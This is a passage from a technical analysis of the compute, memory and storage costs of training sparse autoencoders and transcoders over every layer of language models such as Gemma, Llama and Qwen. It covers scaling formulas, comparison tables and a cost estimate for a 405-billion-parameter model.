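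Skipping the inactive latents could save more here than in an SAE, because most of the parameters are in the decoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimated a possible saving by a factor of up to half the number of layers, which is 13 for Gemma 2 2B and 21 for 9B. They hadn't written routines to do this, and warned that with them the network would be even more likely to limit the speed. The routines would also have to ignore the gradient that JumpReLU passes to some inactive latents during training.

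### Anthropic's stored activations

Like Google, Anthropic stores activations before training. Ameisen and colleagues write them to a distributed file system, which spreads files over many machines, and load them during training. Recording all L layers sends L times as much data over the network as recording one.

A cross-layer transcoder needs two vectors per layer for each token, the residual stream that it reads and the MLP output that it predicts. At 16 bits per number, the training data for Gemma 2 2B would fill about 240 TB:

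2 × 26 × 2,304 × 2 bytes × 10⁹ tokens = 2.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

For Gemma 2 9B it would fill 1.8 PB. At $20 per terabyte, storing those files for a month would cost about $4,800 and $36,000, several times the cost of the chips for training.

Generating the activations again would cost far less. Running the 9B model on 3 billion tokens takes 5.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, less than 1% of the compute for training its cross-layer transcoder. Anthropic could at least reuse its stored activations, since it trained transcoders of various sizes, from 300,000 latents up.

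Storage also makes shuffling easier. Ameisen and colleagues found that training on tokens in their original order gave significantly worse results, though they suspect that a partial shuffle would work as well as a full one. A buffer of 500,000 tokens, like Llama Scope's, would need about 300 GB for the 9B model. That is a lot for a single machine, but much less than the 6.4 TB of chip memory that the transcoder itself would need at 16 bytes per parameter.

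### Smaller aims in 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to decompose whole models. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. His reasons include that misbehaviour in current models needs investigating and that models' written reasoning may come to reveal less of what they are doing.

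The team still uses SAEs for such investigations, and some of the newer ones need much less data. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe a dictionary trained on the average activation over a whole turn of conversation instead of on each token. The researchers used a collection of a million conversations and the middle layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. If the conversations had four turns each, the averages would take up about 29 GB at 16 bits, although the model would still have to process every token. Claude chose the turn-averaged latents over the per-token ones as a description of a turn 77% of the time. They were less useful for picking out one turn from ten, with 74% correct against 95% for the per-token latents. Averaging also discards the order of tokens, so these dictionaries can't replace a full-model suite for tracing circuits.

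Large dictionaries now need less hardware to train, too. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire trained a dictionary of 1,048,576 latents on a single chip by using lower-precision arithmetic for everything except the optimizer's running averages. Anthropic's smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has the same number of latents. The tests covered one layer each of two small models. For one of them, Gemma 2 2B, training a dictionary of that size entirely in 32 bits would need about 77 GB for the weights, gradients and running averages alone, nearly all the memory of an 80 GB chip.

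Using the model's own neurons avoids the compute needed to train a dictionary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected MLP neurons by what activates them and what they add to the residual stream. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did.

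## How the ratio changes with width, depth and dictionary size

Among suites that cover every layer of a model, the estimated compute ratio ranges from about 0.2% to over 100%. Google published the three figures marked "reported" in the table. The others are calculated with the 12dM rule.

| Model and dictionaries | Coverage | Parameter ratio | Token ratio | Compute ratio | Activations stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
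| Gemma 2 9B, against all of Gemma Scope | Every layer of two models, three sites | 135 | 0.11% | 15% (reported) | 20 PiB (reported) |
| Gemma 2 2B, its own part of Gemma Scope | Every layer, three sites | 94 | 0.49% | 46% | 5 PiB |
| Gemma 3, five base models, Gemma Scope 2 | Every layer, three sites and transcoders | 100 | 0.07% | 7% | 110 PB (reported) |
| Gemma 3 1B, its own part of Gemma Scope 2 | Every layer, three sites and transcoders | 240 | 0.44% | 105% | 4 PB |
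| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama Scope | Every layer, three sites and transcoders | 21 | 0.01% | 0.2% | None |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, transcoders | Every MLP | 4.3 | 0.27% | 1.1% | Unpublished |
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen-Scope | Every layer, residual stream | 4.7 | Up to 0.04% | Up to 0.2% | Unpublished |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen-Scope's 128K dictionaries | Every layer, residual stream | 7.8 (active parameters) | 0.02% | 0.17% | Unpublished |
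| Qwen3-1.7B, instruction-tuned | Every layer, three sites | 33 | 0.014% | 0.46% | Unpublished |
| Gemma 3 4B, five sets of transcoders | Every MLP | 59 | 0.012% | 0.7% | Unpublished |
| Gemma 2 9B, cross-layer transcoder (Anthropic's estimate) | Every MLP | 44 | 0.04% | 1.6% | 1.8 PB |
| GPT-4, 16 million latents | One layer | Unknown | Unknown | 0.5% | About 1 PB, if stored |

The parameter ratios count every dictionary, including versions that differ only in sparsity setting, so the parameter ratio times the token ratio gives the compute ratio. Where token budgets differ within a suite, the token ratio is an average weighted by dictionary size. The token budgets for Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope are assumptions taken from other suites, and GPT-4's width and pretraining compute are also assumptions.

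Differences in the token ratio explain most of the spread in compute share. Gemma Scope's dictionaries for the 2B model took over 200 times as large a share of pretraining compute as Llama Scope's did. They have 4.4 times as many parameters relative to their model, but they trained on about 50 times as large a fraction of the pretraining tokens. Llama Scope compares five open suites by model, site, dictionary size and activation function, but it gives the token count, which is needed to calculate compute, only for its own suite.

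### Why depth cancels

A standard transformer layer has four d × d matrices in its attention block, which hold 4d² parameters in total. Its MLP block has two matrices, one that expands a vector from length d to 4d and one that shrinks it back, which together hold 8d². Each layer therefore has 12d² parameters, and a model with L layers has about N = 12Ld².

A dictionary with expansion factor E has M = Ed latents and therefore 2dM = 2Ed² parameters. With K sites per layer and S sparsity settings, a full-model suite has 2KSELd² parameters. Dividing by N and multiplying by the token ratio t/T gives

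R ≈ (2KSELd² / 12Ld²) × (t/T) = (K × S × E / 6) × (t/T).

The ratio doesn't depend on depth, because each extra layer adds parameters to the model and the suite in the same proportion. It doesn't depend on width either, as long as the expansion factor stays the same. Doubling the width doubles both the length of each dictionary's vectors and the number of latents, which quadruples the dictionary's parameters. The layer's parameters also quadruple. With three sites, one sparsity setting and an expansion factor of 32, the suite has about 16 times as many parameters as the model, whether the model has one billion parameters or 400 billion.

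If the number of latents stays the same instead, E is M/d, and the formula becomes

R ≈ (K × S × M / 6d) × (t/T).

The ratio then halves each time the width doubles.

### Where the approximation fails

The approximation overstates the parameter ratio for every suite below, usually by between an eighth and a third.

| One sparsity setting | Approximate parameter ratio | Actual parameter ratio |
|---|---|---|
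| Qwen3-8B, 64K latents, residual stream | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Llama Scope, both sizes, four dictionaries each per layer | 27 | 21 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,072 latents, three sites | 18 | 13.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B, 262,144 latents, three sites | 24 | 18 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 128K latents, residual stream | 10.7 | 7.8 (active) |
| Gemma 3 270M, 262,144 latents, three sites | 205 | 81 |

Part of the error comes from the MLP blocks. Most current models use gated MLPs, which have three matrices instead of two, and developers choose their width. Excluding embeddings, Gemma 2 9B has about 15.4d² parameters per layer instead of 12d².

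The 12Ld² count leaves out embeddings. This hardly matters for a large model, but it is the main reason the estimate for Gemma 3 270M is so far off.

The formula uses d for every site, but the attention vector's length can differ from d. The dimensions below are from *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026). Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads of 128 numbers, which matches its width of 4,096. Gemma 2 2B has 8 heads of 256, for a length of 2,048 against a width of 2,304. Qwen3-4B also has 32 heads of 128, but its width is only 2,560, so a dictionary on the concatenated heads would have 60% more parameters than one on the residual stream, and a three-site suite would have 20% more than the formula gives. He et al. avoided this increase by reading the attention output after the block's final matrix, which converts it back to length d.

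The formula uses the number of active parameters, which in a mixture-of-experts model has no fixed relation to Ld², because developers choose the size of the experts and how many of them process each token. The right expansion factor is also less certain. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether a model's own neurons detect common word pairs. In dense models, the text that most activated the best neuron for a pair almost never contained that pair, but in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, it did for 20% of pairs. This suggests that mixture-of-experts models represent finer distinctions than their active parameter count would indicate, so they may need larger dictionaries, which would raise the ratio.

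The ratio grows with depth for cross-layer transcoders. In a model with L layers, a cross-layer transcoder has (L + 3)/4 times as many parameters as ordinary transcoders with the same number of latents, which is about 7 times for 26 layers and 11 times for 42. Draye and colleagues trained two at an expansion factor of 32, one with 1.7 billion parameters for GPT-2 (12 layers) and one with 20 billion for Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers). These are about 14 and 16 times as large as the models, although they cover only the MLP blocks.

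The larger run took 17.6 hours on eight H100s to process 307 million tokens. By the full count of 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, the chips ran at about 7.5% of their peak speed, compared with the 50% assumed in Anthropic's estimates for Gemma 2. Cross-layer transcoders could therefore need several times more chip-hours than estimated.

Skipping the zeros can slow the growth in arithmetic. McDougall and colleagues report that when they used a version of OpenAI's sparse routines for their multi-layer dictionaries, the arithmetic grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. Depth then roughly cancels out of the compute ratio. The parameters still grow with the square of depth, so the team had to split the decoders across many chips.

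They also saved time by building each multi-layer dictionary from finished single-layer ones. Simply joining these produced many duplicates, because neighbouring layers have latents for the same concept. To reduce duplication, they went through the layers in order and, for each latent they chose, excluded the most similar latent in each later layer.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more drastic saving that they haven't tested. Each latent would have one decoder direction, and matrices shared by all latents would translate it from one layer to another. For Gemma 2 9B, the shared matrices would have about 11 billion parameters. With 5 million latents, the whole transcoder would have 47 billion parameters instead of 403 billion.

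### Four rules for dictionary size

The formula gives R for a particular dictionary size, so whether R rises or falls as models get larger depends on the rule used to choose the dictionary size.

The next table applies four rules to models with the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 family. It assumes three sites, one sparsity setting and 15 trillion pretraining tokens, the approximate figure that *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) gives for Llama 3.1. Each dictionary trains on 8 billion tokens under the first three rules and 16 billion under the last, the number Google used for its million-latent dictionaries.

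| Rule | Parameter ratio | 1B (16 layers, width 2,048) | 8B (32 layers, width 4,096) | 70B (80 layers, width 8,192) | 405B (126 layers, width 16,384) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size: 131,072 latents | KSM/6d | 1.7% | 0.85% | 0.43% | 0.21% |
| Fixed expansion: 32 times the width | KSE/6 | 0.85% | 0.85% | 0.85% | 0.85% |
| Each dictionary has as many parameters as the model | KSL | 2.6% | 5.1% | 13% | 20% |
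| A latent for any concept that occurs once in a million tokens | KSM/6d, with M of 1 million | 26% | 13% | 6.5% | 3.3% |

Google used the same dictionary sizes for small and large models in Gemma Scope 2, which lowers the dictionaries' compute and storage relative to the model's as models grow. It probably also makes the dictionaries worse, because Gao and colleagues found that larger models need more latents to reach the same error. Google's transcoders for Gemma 3 also suggest this. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, at a constant dictionary size, the share of latents that closely match one of the model's own neurons rose from 3.6% in the 1B model to 17.7% in the 27B model. The share rises because larger models have more neurons, and it leaves fewer latents for everything else.

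Fixed expansion, which *Qwen-Scope* uses for dense models, keeps the number of latents proportional to the model's width, but R stays constant only if the token budget doesn't change as dictionaries get larger. *Cross-Layer TopK* uses 3.2 billion tokens for every dictionary size on Qwen3-8B, because the reconstruction loss had levelled off by then. If the budget has to grow as M^0.65, as OpenAI measured for GPT-4, the share for the 405B model rises from 0.85% to about 2%, while the share for the 8B model stays the same. Under that law, R stays constant only if the number of latents grows as d^0.6, or by about 52% for each doubling of the width.

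The third rule, which gives each dictionary as many parameters as the model, makes R grow with depth. Under this rule 2dM = 12Ld², so M = 6Ld and the expansion factor is six times the number of layers. For the 405B model that means 12 million latents at each site, and 8 billion tokens would be far too few to train them. If tokens grow as M^0.65 from 8 billion at 131,072 latents, training the suite would take nearly four times the model's pretraining compute. There is no obvious reason for a dictionary at one site to match the whole model, since each site carries only part of the model's computation. Matching the whole suite's parameter count to the model's takes much less compute, and R is then the token ratio, or 0.05% here.

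The last rule sets the dictionary's size by how rare a concept it should find. Anthropic's tests on Claude 3 Sonnet suggest that a concept occurring once in F tokens needs a dictionary of about F working latents. This number doesn't depend on the model's size, so for a given concept the share falls as models get wider. Targeting a concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens instead of once in a million multiplies the compute by 45 if training tokens grow as M^0.65, and by 100 if they grow in proportion to the latents. The 405B model would then need about 1.5 times its pretraining compute in the first case and three times in the second. Of the four rules, only this one connects a dictionary's size to its contents, but the evidence for it comes from three dictionaries on a single layer.

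### The break-even size on Gemma 2 9B

At some dictionary size, training one dictionary per site takes as much compute as pretraining the model. For Gemma 2 9B, the three sites of all 42 layers need 2 × 11,264 × 42 = 946,176 parameters for each latent per dictionary. With 8 billion training tokens, the token ratio is one thousandth, so the suite breaks even when it has 1,000 times as many parameters as the model:

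M = 1,000 × 9.24 × 10⁹ / 946,176 = 9.8 million latents.

This is 75 times the size of Gemma Scope's 131,072-latent dictionaries, and 8 billion tokens would probably not be enough to train dictionaries this large. The break-even size depends heavily on how fast the token budget grows with dictionary size. Each row below starts from 8 billion tokens at 131,072 latents.

| Growth of the token budget | Break-even latents per dictionary | Tokens per dictionary |
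|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 million | 8 billion |
| As M^(1/3), Google's increase between 131,072 and a million latents | 3.3 million | 24 billion |
| As M^0.65, OpenAI's measurement for convergence | 1.8 million | 44 billion |
| In proportion to M | 1.1 million | 69 billion |

Ameisen and colleagues increased the number of training steps slightly more slowly than the number of latents, which would put the break-even size between the last two rows. They call this a rough best guess.

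The break-even size is 9.8 million latents at a fixed 8 billion tokens and 1.8 million if tokens grow as M^0.65, but other choices can change it by as much as the token budget does. With ideal sparse routines, the two sizes would be 59 million and 5.3 million. With dictionaries for only the residual stream and full matrix multiplications, they would be 31 million and 3.6 million. Counting the compute for Gemma 2 9B's distillation labels would roughly double the pretraining total, raising the original sizes to about 20 million and 2.7 million.

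These figures help in judging Anthropic's claim that finding all of a model's features in every layer would take more compute than training the model. By the frequency rule, a dictionary of 1.8 million latents has an even chance of including a concept that occurs about once in 1.8 million tokens, or roughly once in 15 or 20 novels. Such a concept would have appeared more than 4 million times in Gemma 2 9B's pretraining data. One that occurs once in a billion tokens would have appeared about 8,000 times, which is plausibly enough for the model to learn something about it. Giving every concept that rare its own latent at every site would take about 34,000 times the model's pretraining compute if tokens grow as M^0.65. If finding all the features means this, the claim holds by a wide margin, as it did for the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model.

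The calculation assumes that every concept needs a latent at every site. The suite at the 1.8-million break-even size would have 226 million latents, and many of them would represent the same thing at different layers. Lieberum and colleagues say that many of Gemma Scope's 30 million latents probably overlap. The number of distinct features a method can find with a given amount of compute therefore depends on how much of this repetition it can avoid.

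Completeness could also mean finding every feature that training recovers reliably. When Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated training runs at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the number of latents that reappeared rose slowly with dictionary size.

| Latents in the transcoder | Latents that reappeared |
|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 |
| 1 million | 22,000 |

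Going from 32,000 latents to a million multiplies the compute per token by 32 but yields only 2.2 times as many repeatable latents. The last fourfold increase in size adds only 8% to their number. If this pattern held across layers and models, a suite with every repeatable feature would take far less compute than pretraining. But the transcoders trained briefly, and short training hurts the widest ones most, so longer runs might yield more repeatable latents. A latent that doesn't reappear in another run can still be useful. The transcoders represented many interpretable concepts, such as word pairs, that had no matching neuron, and most latents of this kind changed from run to run.

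Anthropic's claim is therefore a good reason to doubt that current methods can ever list every feature in a model, but it is not a reliable estimate of the compute needed for a useful suite of dictionaries.

### Storage follows its own rule

Stored activations take up L × d × K × t × b bytes regardless of dictionary size, where b is the number of bytes per value. For a given number of tokens, storage grows with depth times width, while the model's parameter count grows with depth times the square of width.

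Activation storage grows more slowly than the number of parameters, N. Llama 3.1 405B has 50 times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B, but storing its activations for the same number of tokens would take only 16 times as many bytes. If depth and width grow in proportion, storage grows as N^(2/3).

Dictionary size can still affect storage through the token budget. If the number of training tokens t grows as M^0.65, doubling the number of latents M increases storage by 57%, unless the team repeats activations during training. At the break-even size of 1.8 million latents, the activations for Gemma 2 9B would take up about 73 PiB, compared with 13.4 PiB for 8 billion tokens.

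Reading speed follows another simple rule. An activation takes up 4d bytes at 32 bits, and training one dictionary on it takes 12dM operations, so each byte supplies enough data for 3M operations. The width cancels. At half of peak speed, eight of Google's TPUv3 chips do about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so with 131,072 latents they need

5 × 10¹⁴ / (3 × 131,072) = 1.3 × 10⁹ bytes per second,

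which fits the requirement of more than 1 GiB per second that Lieberum and colleagues give. A dictionary four times as large would need a quarter of that speed on the same chips. A team that scales up both its models and its dictionaries will need more disk space, but each chip will need less data per second.

### A suite for a 405-billion-parameter model

No public suite covers a dense model anywhere near the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The 12Ld² formula works well for this model, giving 406 billion parameters from 126 layers and a width of 16,384. At an expansion factor of 32, each dictionary would have 524,288 latents. One dictionary at each of three sites in every layer would require

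2 × 16,384 × 524,288 × 3 × 126 = 6.5 trillion parameters,

which is 16 times as many as the model has. Meta's reported compute implies about 15.6 trillion pretraining tokens, so training on 8 billion gives a compute ratio of 16 × 8 × 10⁹ / (15.6 × 10¹²) = 0.8%.

Training the dictionaries would take 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs, which is less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining but about as much as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. That is 175,000 H100-hours at half of peak speed, which would cost about $525,000 at $3 an hour. The finished dictionaries would take up 13 TB at 16 bits per parameter.

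Storing all the activations would be much harder. At 32 bits, they would take up

126 × 16,384 × 3 × 8 × 10⁹ × 4 = 2.0 × 10¹⁷ bytes,

or about 200 PB. That is nearly twice what Google stored for the whole of Gemma Scope 2, and roughly 3,000 times the size of the model's entire pretraining text at 4 bytes per token. At $20 per terabyte, one month of storage would cost $4 million, or more than seven times the cost of training the dictionaries. Running the model once to produce the activations would cost only about $11,000.

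The team could avoid this storage by working through the model one layer at a time. It would run a single layer on all 8 billion tokens, store the activations at its three sites, and train that layer's dictionaries. The stored residual stream is also the input to the next layer, so the model would still process each token only once. The disks would hold about 1.6 PB at a time, costing about $31,000 a month. But the team would have to delete each layer's activations before knowing whether it might want to retrain those dictionaries.

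Training every dictionary at once would need no disk storage for activations. *Cross-Layer TopK* describes a memory buffer that holds two vectors from each of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers for each of 163,840 tokens, or 97 GB at 16 bits. The program takes at most 512 tokens from each passage and discards the rest, so that every batch mixes many texts. A buffer of the same length for the 405B model, with three vectors per layer, would need 2 TB. The dictionaries would need 104 TB of chip memory at 16 bytes per parameter, or about 1,300 H100s. At half of peak speed, those chips would finish training in less than six days.

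These figures are based on a fixed 8 billion tokens per dictionary, the number Google used for dictionaries a quarter of this size. If the number of tokens grows with dictionary size M as M^0.65, each dictionary would need about 20 billion, raising the share of pretraining compute to 2% and the storage to nearly 500 PB. Training the original suite in six sparsity settings would raise its share of pretraining compute to 5% without increasing storage.

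Training a cross-layer transcoder with the same number of latents per layer on 8 billion tokens would take about 9% of pretraining compute, even though it covers only the MLP blocks. It would have 70 trillion parameters and need 1.1 PB of chip memory, about as much as 14,000 H100s have.
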